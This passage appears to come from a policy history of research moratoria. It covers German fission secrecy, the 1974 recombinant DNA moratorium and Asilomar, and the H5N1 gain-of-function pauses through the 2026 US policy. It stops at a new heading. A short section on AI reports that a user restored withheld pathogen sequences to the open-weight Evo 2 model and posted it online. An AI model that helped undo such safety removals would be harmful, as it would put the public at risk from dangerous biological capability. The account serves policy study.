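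There is, however, some evidence that Germany could have obtained purer graphite. In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied it for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg agreed that this would probably have been possible if the authorities had been more interested. Publishing the American figure might have made them more interested. But Park and colleagues suspect that the manager was thinking of hotter furnaces, which remove metals but not boron. A small batch for an experiment would also have been much easier to supply than the 350 tons in Fermi's first reactor.

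It isn't clear that Bothe's measurement led the army to choose heavy water over carbon. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, say the army made that choice in May 1940, eight months before his test, but also that it based the choice on the test. Bothe was still recommending a carbon reactor in June 1940, so the May decision can't have seemed final to everyone.

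Publication would probably have corrected the scientific error sooner. Heisenberg himself had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns, and an American measurement would have strengthened Hanle's case for boron. But publication wouldn't have given Germany the coke, and a reactor was still a long way from a bomb. Historians generally think that German officials and scientists didn't expect a bomb in time for the war, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

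The Germans' response to the letter on element 93 is a rough guide to what they would have done with the graphite figure. The letter showed German physicists that element 93 decays into a long-lived element 94, now called plutonium. The army's 1942 review praised element 94 as a possible explosive, but Popp and colleagues found that the project had done no work on it. If the Germans did so little with a clue to the bomb itself, the graphite figure would probably not have changed the war. Keeping it secret may also have held back the British, who were allies but followed the French in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

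### What the silence gave away

Readers of the journals could see that research was missing. During the war TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research wasn't secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, so he knew what research to expect. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

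By then Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter mattered. Open publication had earlier prompted similar appeals. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) called for military work on atomic energy, citing recent research mostly published abroad. The publication hold kept later results from Soviet readers, but Flerov inferred from it that there were results worth hiding.

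Allied scientists read German journals in the same way and drew the opposite conclusion. The journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the physicists a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, who reviewed the German literature for the British, was reassured that there was no crash programme. He was right, but a government with a secret project could have had its physicists keep publishing on other subjects. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a new German paper on uranium might be a deliberate deception.

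## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. According to Time's *Doomsday*, nobody had tried this kind of self-policing since the physicists of 1939. Unlike the physicists, who had wanted to continue their research and hide the results, the biologists stopped some of their research and kept publishing. Their moratorium lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, in California, replaced it with safety rules. Laboratories found those rules harder to follow once they were racing to make human insulin.

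### Joining DNA from different organisms

DNA has the same chemical structure in every living thing, so biologists can join a piece from a frog to a piece from a bacterium. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, and Ronald Davis showed how easy this could be with an enzyme called EcoRI. EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs, leaving a short single strand at each cut end. These ends all match, so any two pieces cut with EcoRI will stick together, and a second enzyme seals the join. The product is called recombinant DNA.

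To copy a gene, biologists splice it into a vector, usually a plasmid, which is a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome. They then put the plasmid into *E. coli*, the most common laboratory bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too, and it may also make the protein the gene encodes. Bacteria with the human insulin gene could therefore make insulin for diabetics, who at the time relied on insulin from cattle and pigs.

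But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain escaped with a gene that made a toxin or caused tumours, the gene might spread, and nobody could reverse the spread.

### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, and she planned to copy its genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, was alarmed and urged Berg to stop. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first. But he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, and he suspended the work that winter. Mertz had already told him she was dropping her project. She had come to doubt that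 scientists should develop genetic engineering at all, and thought society should decide.

In June 1972 Mertz used the new method to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, then sterilised the product instead of putting it into bacteria. Nine months later Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used her method to make recombinant plasmids that multiplied in *E. coli*. Other researchers had thus quickly developed the general capability, as one would expect from the replacement argument. But Cohen and Boyer used bacterial genes, so their experiment didn't carry the cancer risk that had worried Pollack.

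In January 1973, Berg held a first meeting at Asilomar on the dangers of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer might be well worth even five or ten deaths. Berg then had his laboratory staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. Nobody was ill, but the virus had evidently been getting out of the test tubes.

Boyer announced the plasmid result that June at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small research meetings. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that "certain hybrid molecules may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". They asked for an expert panel, and the Academy turned to Berg. By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer, which made the panel's job more urgent.

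The panel's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins they don't already make.
- Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

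Paul Berg and his colleagues asked researchers only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, so the moratorium didn't forbid the experiments that would lead to insulin. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile science. The moratorium would last until the hazards were better understood or could be contained, and an international meeting early the next year would review progress.

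The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. It helped that the letter's signers included Boyer, Cohen and Davis, who were among the people best able to do the experiments.

### Asilomar: from a stop to graded containment

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the letter, now wanted everyone to get on with their experiments. He interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks. Most of the others agreed on rules for themselves, partly because they feared the government would impose harsher ones.

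*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
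| Low | Copying DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff access only |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses | Gloves, lowered air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Some work with disease-causing bacteria | Airlocks, showers, filtered air, thoroughly tested weak strains |
| Deferred | Genes from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, batches over 10 litres that could make harmful products | No existing precautions thought adequate |

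*The levels agreed at Asilomar in 1975, with some of the experiments assigned to each.*

The kind of experiment Berg had suspended in 1971 was now allowed at the moderate level. But it required bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, and researchers were still developing those, so in practice such work remained on hold after the conference.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into official guidelines in the summer of 1976. It graded laboratories from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of facility used for the deadliest germs. It also graded the bacteria. At the middle grade, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at the top grade researchers also had to test the strain by feeding it to animals. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States, so it could enforce the rules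 by withholding grants.

Berg and colleagues had promised to revise the risk levels up or down as evidence came in, and the evidence was mostly reassuring. Biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches called introns, which animal cells cut out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove introns, so an animal gene taken straight from a chromosome was unlikely to work in them. The NIH began relaxing its rules for the DNA of higher organisms in late 1978, and within a few years researchers concluded that the dangers were minimal.

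### The race to make insulin

By 1976 three groups were trying to make insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer founded that April with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that the university groups worked with natural genetic material. They took messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, from insulin-producing cells and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. This also avoided the problem of introns. Researchers could do this with rat cells in a P3 laboratory, but human cells required P4, and very few places besides military germ-warfare laboratories met that standard.

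The UCSF group was the first to break the rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, began putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria with a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH had approved this plasmid but not yet certified it for use, and he may have confused the two steps. According to Yi, the group learned of the breach on 4 February but went on studying the bacteria before destroying them. Stern, however, reports that the work stopped when Rutter found out, but adds that the group didn't officially tell the NIH. The group then repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid and published in *Science*, which exposed the breach about six months later. Some doubted that the group could have done the published experiment in the three weeks since that plasmid's certification.

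The breach was probably harmless, since Harvard itself was using pBR322 a year later. But the breach set UCSF back only a few weeks, and the group still beat Harvard to the rat gene. An observer in Boyer's laboratory during this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Harvard's group had more trouble with local politics. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months after a dispute over Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory. Gilbert's team spent about a year working at MIT while it waited for the laboratory, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). By mid-1978 the team had bacteria making rat insulin. It went to Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month to try the human gene. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the move to Britain's looser regulations,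 but Stern says the team was looking for a laboratory secure enough to satisfy the American rules.

The team thought it had found the human insulin gene. Back home, it discovered that it had isolated the rat gene again, from traces of old DNA on glass plates brought from Harvard. Gilbert recounts this in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*. Ullrich went to France, where the drug company Eli Lilly had a laboratory and the rules were slightly looser. He failed too, partly because his materials were also contaminated.

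Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects, and he didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 Genentech hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, who could build a gene from purchased chemicals. The NIH rules covered natural DNA because it might carry unknown fragments, such as a hidden virus. A synthetic gene contains only what the chemists put in, so it fell outside the rules. The team first tested the method on somatostatin, a simpler hormone, and succeeded with human insulin on 24 August 1978. Genentech did much of its share of the work in a leased warehouse.

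Exempting synthetic DNA made sense for guarding against hidden viruses, but participants at Asilomar had also worried about gut bacteria making substances that could disturb the body's metabolism. The exemption did not address this risk, since bacteria with the insulin gene make the same hormone whether the gene came from a pancreas or was synthesized chemically.

### What the moratorium changed

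The moratorium itself probably delayed the field by less than a year. Stern calls it a two-year stop, but that includes the time between Asilomar and the NIH rules, when most work could resume under provisional rules. Methods for reading and building DNA improved greatly during those two years. The moratorium explains little of that improvement, because the best-known synthetic gene of the period took 24 researchers nine years. For insulin, the P4 requirement mattered more than the moratorium. UCSF had the rat gene in bacteria by early 1977 and might have tried the human gene that year if the rules had allowed the work in its own laboratory.

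Yi thinks somebody else might have won without Asilomar, and there is good evidence that Asilomar influenced Genentech's method. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Stern gives more weight to the company's single-mindedness. Genentech would fail if it didn't produce insulin, whereas the universities had students to train and preferred natural genes because they reveal more about biology. Riggs and Itakura had also applied for an NIH grant to make somatostatin with synthetic DNA, which suggests the method appealed to them for its own sake. The NIH rejected the application because it saw too little practical use for the project. Gilbert's group didn't seriously attempt human insulin until the summer of 1978, when Genentech was nearly finished, so Genentech might well have won anyway, but the rules made it harder for its rivals to catch up.

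The earlier decision to stop work on SV40 more clearly affected who got the credit. Mertz had the joining method and a recombinant plasmid before Cohen and Boyer, yet they got the patent and she was not legally recognized as an inventor.

The moratorium's effect on safety is harder to judge. If the dangers were minimal, it prevented little harm. But nobody knew in 1974 how serious the dangers were, and blood tests in Berg's laboratory had shown that ordinary working habits weren't keeping viruses away from staff. The pause gave biologists time to agree on better habits and start developing weaker bacteria, both of which would have mattered if the fears had been right.

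### Few laboratories and one main funder

Conditions in 1974 were unusually good for a moratorium. Only a few laboratories had mastered the methods, and their leaders knew each other. The NIH funded most of them, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked his reputation and his grants. The moratorium covered only two types of experiment, and the scientists knew when they would meet to reconsider it. Joliot had refused to keep his fission results secret in 1939 partly because he doubted that others would do the same. The biologists had less reason to worry about this because the most likely defectors had signed the letter.

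Another advantage was that the NIH could change its guidelines more easily than Congress could change a law. *Pathogen Security* presents this flexibility as a strength of self-governance and credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. Legislators proposed bills to control the research at the federal, state and local levels in the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine, none became law.

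The claim that everyone complied with the moratorium can apply only to laboratories whose work other people could see. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

### Who set the agenda

Critics object that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided which risks counted. David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Weapons may have seemed a problem that diplomats had already solved, because the Biological Weapons Convention was due to take effect a month later. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but didn't invite him after he proposed talking about eugenics and control over research. The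 historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), concluded that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends".

Berg later recalled that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", according to *Trust in Science*. He also had a more awkward reason for discretion, because in November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the call for a moratorium. Berg knew about the application before the conference, but most participants didn't. Cobb thinks that if it had become public, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Cohen later said that Stanford would use its licences to make companies follow the NIH rules. Yi finds little evidence that the patent made anyone more careful.

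Events in Cambridge suggest that Berg's fear of the public was exaggerated. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings on the Harvard laboratory, and the city council created a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended stricter precautions than the NIH required, but not a ban. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules eventually helped biotechnology companies, because investors preferred a city that had already settled the argument. About 90 communities around Boston now regulate recombinant DNA, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of those firms anyway, but public involvement didn't drive them away.

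Local rules also filled a gap that scientists had left. The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money, and companies soon accounted for nearly all use of recombinant DNA in the Boston area.

### The 2025 anniversary and AI

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the first conference. They discussed much of what it had left out, including weapons and the influence of business, and newer problems such as mirror bacteria, which researchers might one day build from mirror-image molecules. Some critics still objected to the format. In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

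The participants reached no joint conclusion on whether the 1975 model would work for AI. They had too many subjects to agree on one statement, as their predecessors had, so they published 27 documents, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. The one on AI concerns its use in biotechnology. It borrows the idea of graded containment, proposing levels of access to data and models that depend on the risk, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025). But it says these levels wouldn't be enough without other measures, such as checks on who is using a model.

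The weakened bacteria of the 1970s were supposed to die if they escaped. Developers can also weaken an open-weight AI model before releasing it, but users can try to undo the change. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the sequences of viruses known to cause disease in humans. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

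Cobb, who took part in the 2025 meeting, is more pessimistic about AI in general. He argues that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and that AI is already past that point. The history of insulin supports him only partly. Genentech had investors and a valuable product in sight, but Boyer still chose a method that complied with the rules. However, Genentech was a tiny company that started with $100,000 from a venture capital firm and did its first research in a university laboratory, so it was much less able to ignore the NIH than a large AI company would be to ignore a request from other scientists.

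## Making flu viruses more transmissible: two moratoria

Biologists called their 1974 halt before anyone had put a tumour virus's genes into bacteria. Flu researchers began a year-long pause in January 2012, after two laboratories had already made the more transmissible viruses that frightened people. The US government withheld funding for such experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, and began withholding it again in 2025. These experiments are a form of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute is about the small part of that research that makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease.

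### Two laboratories and their ferrets

H5N1, a bird flu, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It didn't spread from person to person, but health officials feared it might evolve to do so. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories set out to find genetic signs of that change so that officials could watch for them in wild viruses. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. By late 2011, both had made versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people.

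Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Supporters of the work saw it as a warning that H5N1 might evolve in nature to spread between mammals, so governments needed to keep watching it and to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. In 2012, virology.ws' *h5n1 facts not fear* summarised this argument. Critics pointed out that the virus now existed in laboratories, where it could infect a worker, and that a published account might help someone make it on purpose.

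Both sides assumed that ferrets are a good guide to how flu spreads among people. In *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015), Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues later compared 240 estimates of how often infected ferrets and people pass flu to their contacts. Differences in how readily flu subtypes spread among ferrets explained 66 per cent of the differences among people. A virus that spreads well among ferrets is therefore worth worrying about, but it might still spread poorly among people.

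Two groups working independently got similar results at about the same time, which is good evidence for the replacement argument. If either Fouchier or Kawaoka had declined, the other would still have made such a virus. But the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had funded both, and it could have prevented both experiments, at least for a while.

### The fight over publication

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed both and recommended that the journals publish them without the details that would help someone misuse the results. Its recommendation was not binding, and its chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the full results. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced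 potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent in science for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after submission.

When Gregory Breit kept fission papers out of American journals in 1940, most readers didn't know what the papers contained. Fouchier, however, had already announced his result at a flu conference, so the board could hide his method but flu laboratories knew that one existed.

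In March 2012 officials called the board to Bethesda, Maryland, to look at revised drafts. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) tells the story through one member, the virologist Michael Imperiale. A foreign government had judged one draft too risky to post or email. Publishing with redactions was no longer realistic, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. The board backed one paper unanimously and the other by 12 to 6, and both appeared that year.

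Imperiale found the public health argument compelling, but he remembers sitting exhausted at the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen if he was wrong. The viruses would have existed however he voted. A board that first sees an experiment when it reaches a journal can limit who learns from it, but is too late to prevent an accident with what the experiment produced.

### The researchers' own moratorium

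In January 2012, while the papers were still in dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day research pause. They defended their research as safe and important but accepted that the public wanted a debate. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the signatories agreed to do no work that made highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

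This boundary was narrow, and a flu researcher would have had little trouble telling which side an experiment fell on. It applied to the signatories regardless of where they worked or who funded them. Few other people could have taken their place. Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest gain-of-function work.

The signatories extended the moratorium for almost eight months, and then three leading flu researchers called for work to resume. In January 2013, all 39 signatories and one more colleague declared the moratorium over. They pointed to a December 2012 workshop where NIH had asked flu researchers from several countries about draft rules. NIH issued the rules in February 2013.

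The moratorium's signatories gave up a year of further experiments, and NIH had time to write rules it should probably have had already. Both papers came out during the moratorium, so it didn't keep the original results from anyone. A laboratory that hadn't signed could study them while the researchers who produced them held off on further experiments.

Under the 2013 rules, NIH would fund the creation of a more transmissible H5N1 only if the same virus could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this condition "No Blue Sky" and considers it the most important in the history of these policies. Studying a virus that would never evolve naturally protects nobody, and such a virus could start a pandemic only by escaping from the laboratory that made it.

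### The funding pause of 2014

The second moratorium followed a run of accidents at US government laboratories. In June 2014 dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July someone found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at NIH. Then news broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these incidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus, but if the country's leading laboratories could lose track of smallpox, it was harder to trust any laboratory with a new pandemic virus.

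That July the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, helped gather about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium, but others thought that went too far, so they settled on a statement asking researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. Hundreds of scientists signed each statement.

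On 17 October the White House paused funding from every federal agency for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily through the air in mammals. An agency's head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

This boundary was less clear than the one the flu researchers had set for themselves. It covered three groups of viruses, including ordinary seasonal flu, and it depended on predicting what an experiment would produce. Kawaoka said in Nature's *U.S. suspends risky disease research* that he would comply once he understood which of his projects it affected. Andrew Pekosz, at Johns Hopkins, had to halt all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he wasn't proposing to make a new virus. Christopher Brooke, at the University of Illinois, lost a few months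 of work on a strain he describes as low-risk.

Others became wary of the whole subject. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received some weakened bird flu viruses. Biosafety officers decided the viruses came under special regulations and brought the police to confiscate them, and then the FBI called her. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university told Undark that it had followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids experiments that might cause similar trouble, even useful ones, and she thinks many of her colleagues do too.

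### Multiplying a small chance by a large death toll

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, put the case against the experiments as a calculation in 2014. It estimates the deaths to expect from one laboratory working with such a virus for one year:

expected deaths = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection starts a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

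In an invented example, a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of infecting a worker each year, 1 in 10 such infections starts a pandemic, and the pandemic kills 10 million people. The chance of a pandemic is then 1 in 10,000 a year, and the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would together have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. If only 1 infection in 100 starts a pandemic, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year. If half of them do and the pandemic kills 100 million people, it rises to 50,000. People who agree on the formula can therefore reach answers hundreds of times apart.

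Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate research programme, under optimistic assumptions about accidents, would put many lives at risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby concluded that the ferret experiments were too dangerous to do.

Fouchier disputed the estimates of infection risk, which came from reports that American laboratories had made to the CDC between 2004 and 2010 about the theft, loss and release of many dangerous agents. In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) described a laboratory that he considered far better protected than the risk figures assumed. Only experienced staff could enter, and they worked in pairs when handling animals. They did every experiment inside closed cabinets and still wore masks and protective suits. All had been vaccinated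 against H5N1. These measures should lower both the chance of an infection and the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on.

The American reports also contained no accidental infections with viruses, which helped his case. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that the absence of recorded infections doesn't prove there is no risk. If each laboratory's risk is p a year, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 per cent once p is larger than about 3/n. So 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 3 in 1,000. Accidental infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and laboratories everywhere tend to underreport them.

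Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may be unfair to a careful one, but no single laboratory can prove how careful it is from its own record. Ten years without an incident rule out only a risk above about 26 per cent a year. Anyone judging a particular laboratory therefore has to rely on either the average or the laboratory's description of its own precautions.

### Whether safer experiments would do

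Supporters say the work has two main benefits. If researchers know which changes in H5N1 are dangerous, officials who find one in wild birds can act early. Governments can also use the results to decide which vaccines to prepare. Kawaoka said his research had already helped with this by showing that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

Lipsitch doubted that laboratory findings carry over to nature. A drug-resistant flu that spread around the world in the late 2000s had a mutation that virologists had earlier put into a common flu strain, where it crippled the virus. As that strain kept evolving outside the laboratory, the same mutation became an advantage. An official who relied on the laboratory result would have been reassured about a virus that was about to spread.

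He and Galvani also argued that safer research could supply the information governments need. They borrowed a rule from the Nuremberg Code, which governs experiments on people. The rule allows researchers to risk human life only if the benefit is large enough and no safer method would achieve it. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that, on this view, a risky experiment should be judged by how much it adds to what safer ones would have shown. Kawaoka replied that the alternatives weren't good enough.

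Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is whether H5N1 itself can become transmissible in mammals, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that without making such a virus. Another is how to prepare for the next flu pandemic. There are many other ways to spend money on that, and the stockpile Kawaoka recommends would have been a sensible precaution even if the virus had not spread among the ferrets.

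Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, objected to weighing benefits in advance because nobody can predict where the next good result will come from. Epstein accepts this for most basic research, where a failed project wastes only money and effort. But if a project could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk, the hope of an unexpected discovery isn't enough. Epstein's distinction seems right, and it doesn't depend on trusting the exact figures in the risk calculation.

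### The review that replaced the pause

*Nature* reported in 2014 that the government's advisers expected to finish the process within a year, but it took more than three. It included two international meetings, a commissioned risk-benefit study and new recommendations from the biosecurity board. In December 2017 HHS adopted a review process and lifted the pause for its own grants. The pause stayed in force for any other department that hadn't set up such a process.

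The review covered proposals likely to create a virus that would both spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. A committee above NIH considered eight criteria, including whether:

- the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic;
- the benefits to society justified the risks;
- no safer method would answer the question equally well;
- the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident.

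Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt, even if they produced such a virus.

The committee examined four proposals in seven years. Two came from projects frozen since 2014, and it approved both with changes. It let a third go ahead without its riskiest parts and turned down the fourth in 2024. People who had helped design the policy were surprised that there were so few. Epstein compares the number with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create viruses of this kind. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most such work was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

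Review could be painfully slow for the few who did face the committee. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that had already appeared in the covid virus, using a weakened version. The researchers had no template for the safety documents and spent hundreds of hours on them. In July 2024 the committee refused the application, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

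### From the 2024 policy to the ban

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that would take effect a year later. It covered viruses that cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" condition, a change Epstein finds difficult to explain. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus.

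On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 federal oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the policy to be replaced and for "dangerous" gain-of-function research to halt in the meantime. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would end funding for such work in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspend it everywhere else. The suspension allowed no exceptions, unlike the 2014 pause.

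NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so its prominence on a list of pandemic threats is surprising. The campaign group Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that NIH deputy director Matthew Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. According to NIH's account, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the order required a list of every project that might qualify, and staff had wrongly shortened it. Both accounts could be true, because a rule that stops all potentially dangerous work will also stop studies that experts consider safe.

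The replacement took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes may go ahead if a new independent body finds that it doesn't meet the definition of banned research. A scientist who misjudges the difference may lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, so researchers may generally use federal money to design a new virus on a computer but not to build a dangerous one.

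| Stop | Whom it bound | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | The scientists who signed, in any country | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Anyone using US federal money | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals |
| From May 2025 | Anyone using US federal money | Work that might have any of seven outcomes, in any disease-causing agent |

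*The voluntary moratorium and the two federal funding stops. The 2017 end date applies to HHS.*

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thinks agencies could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The timetable is also unclear, because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance (mid-November 2026) and another gives them 180 (mid-January 2027). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and says the suspended projects will stay paused until the guidance and the new review body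 both exist. All 40 projects were still paused in September.

### Work on the other side of the line

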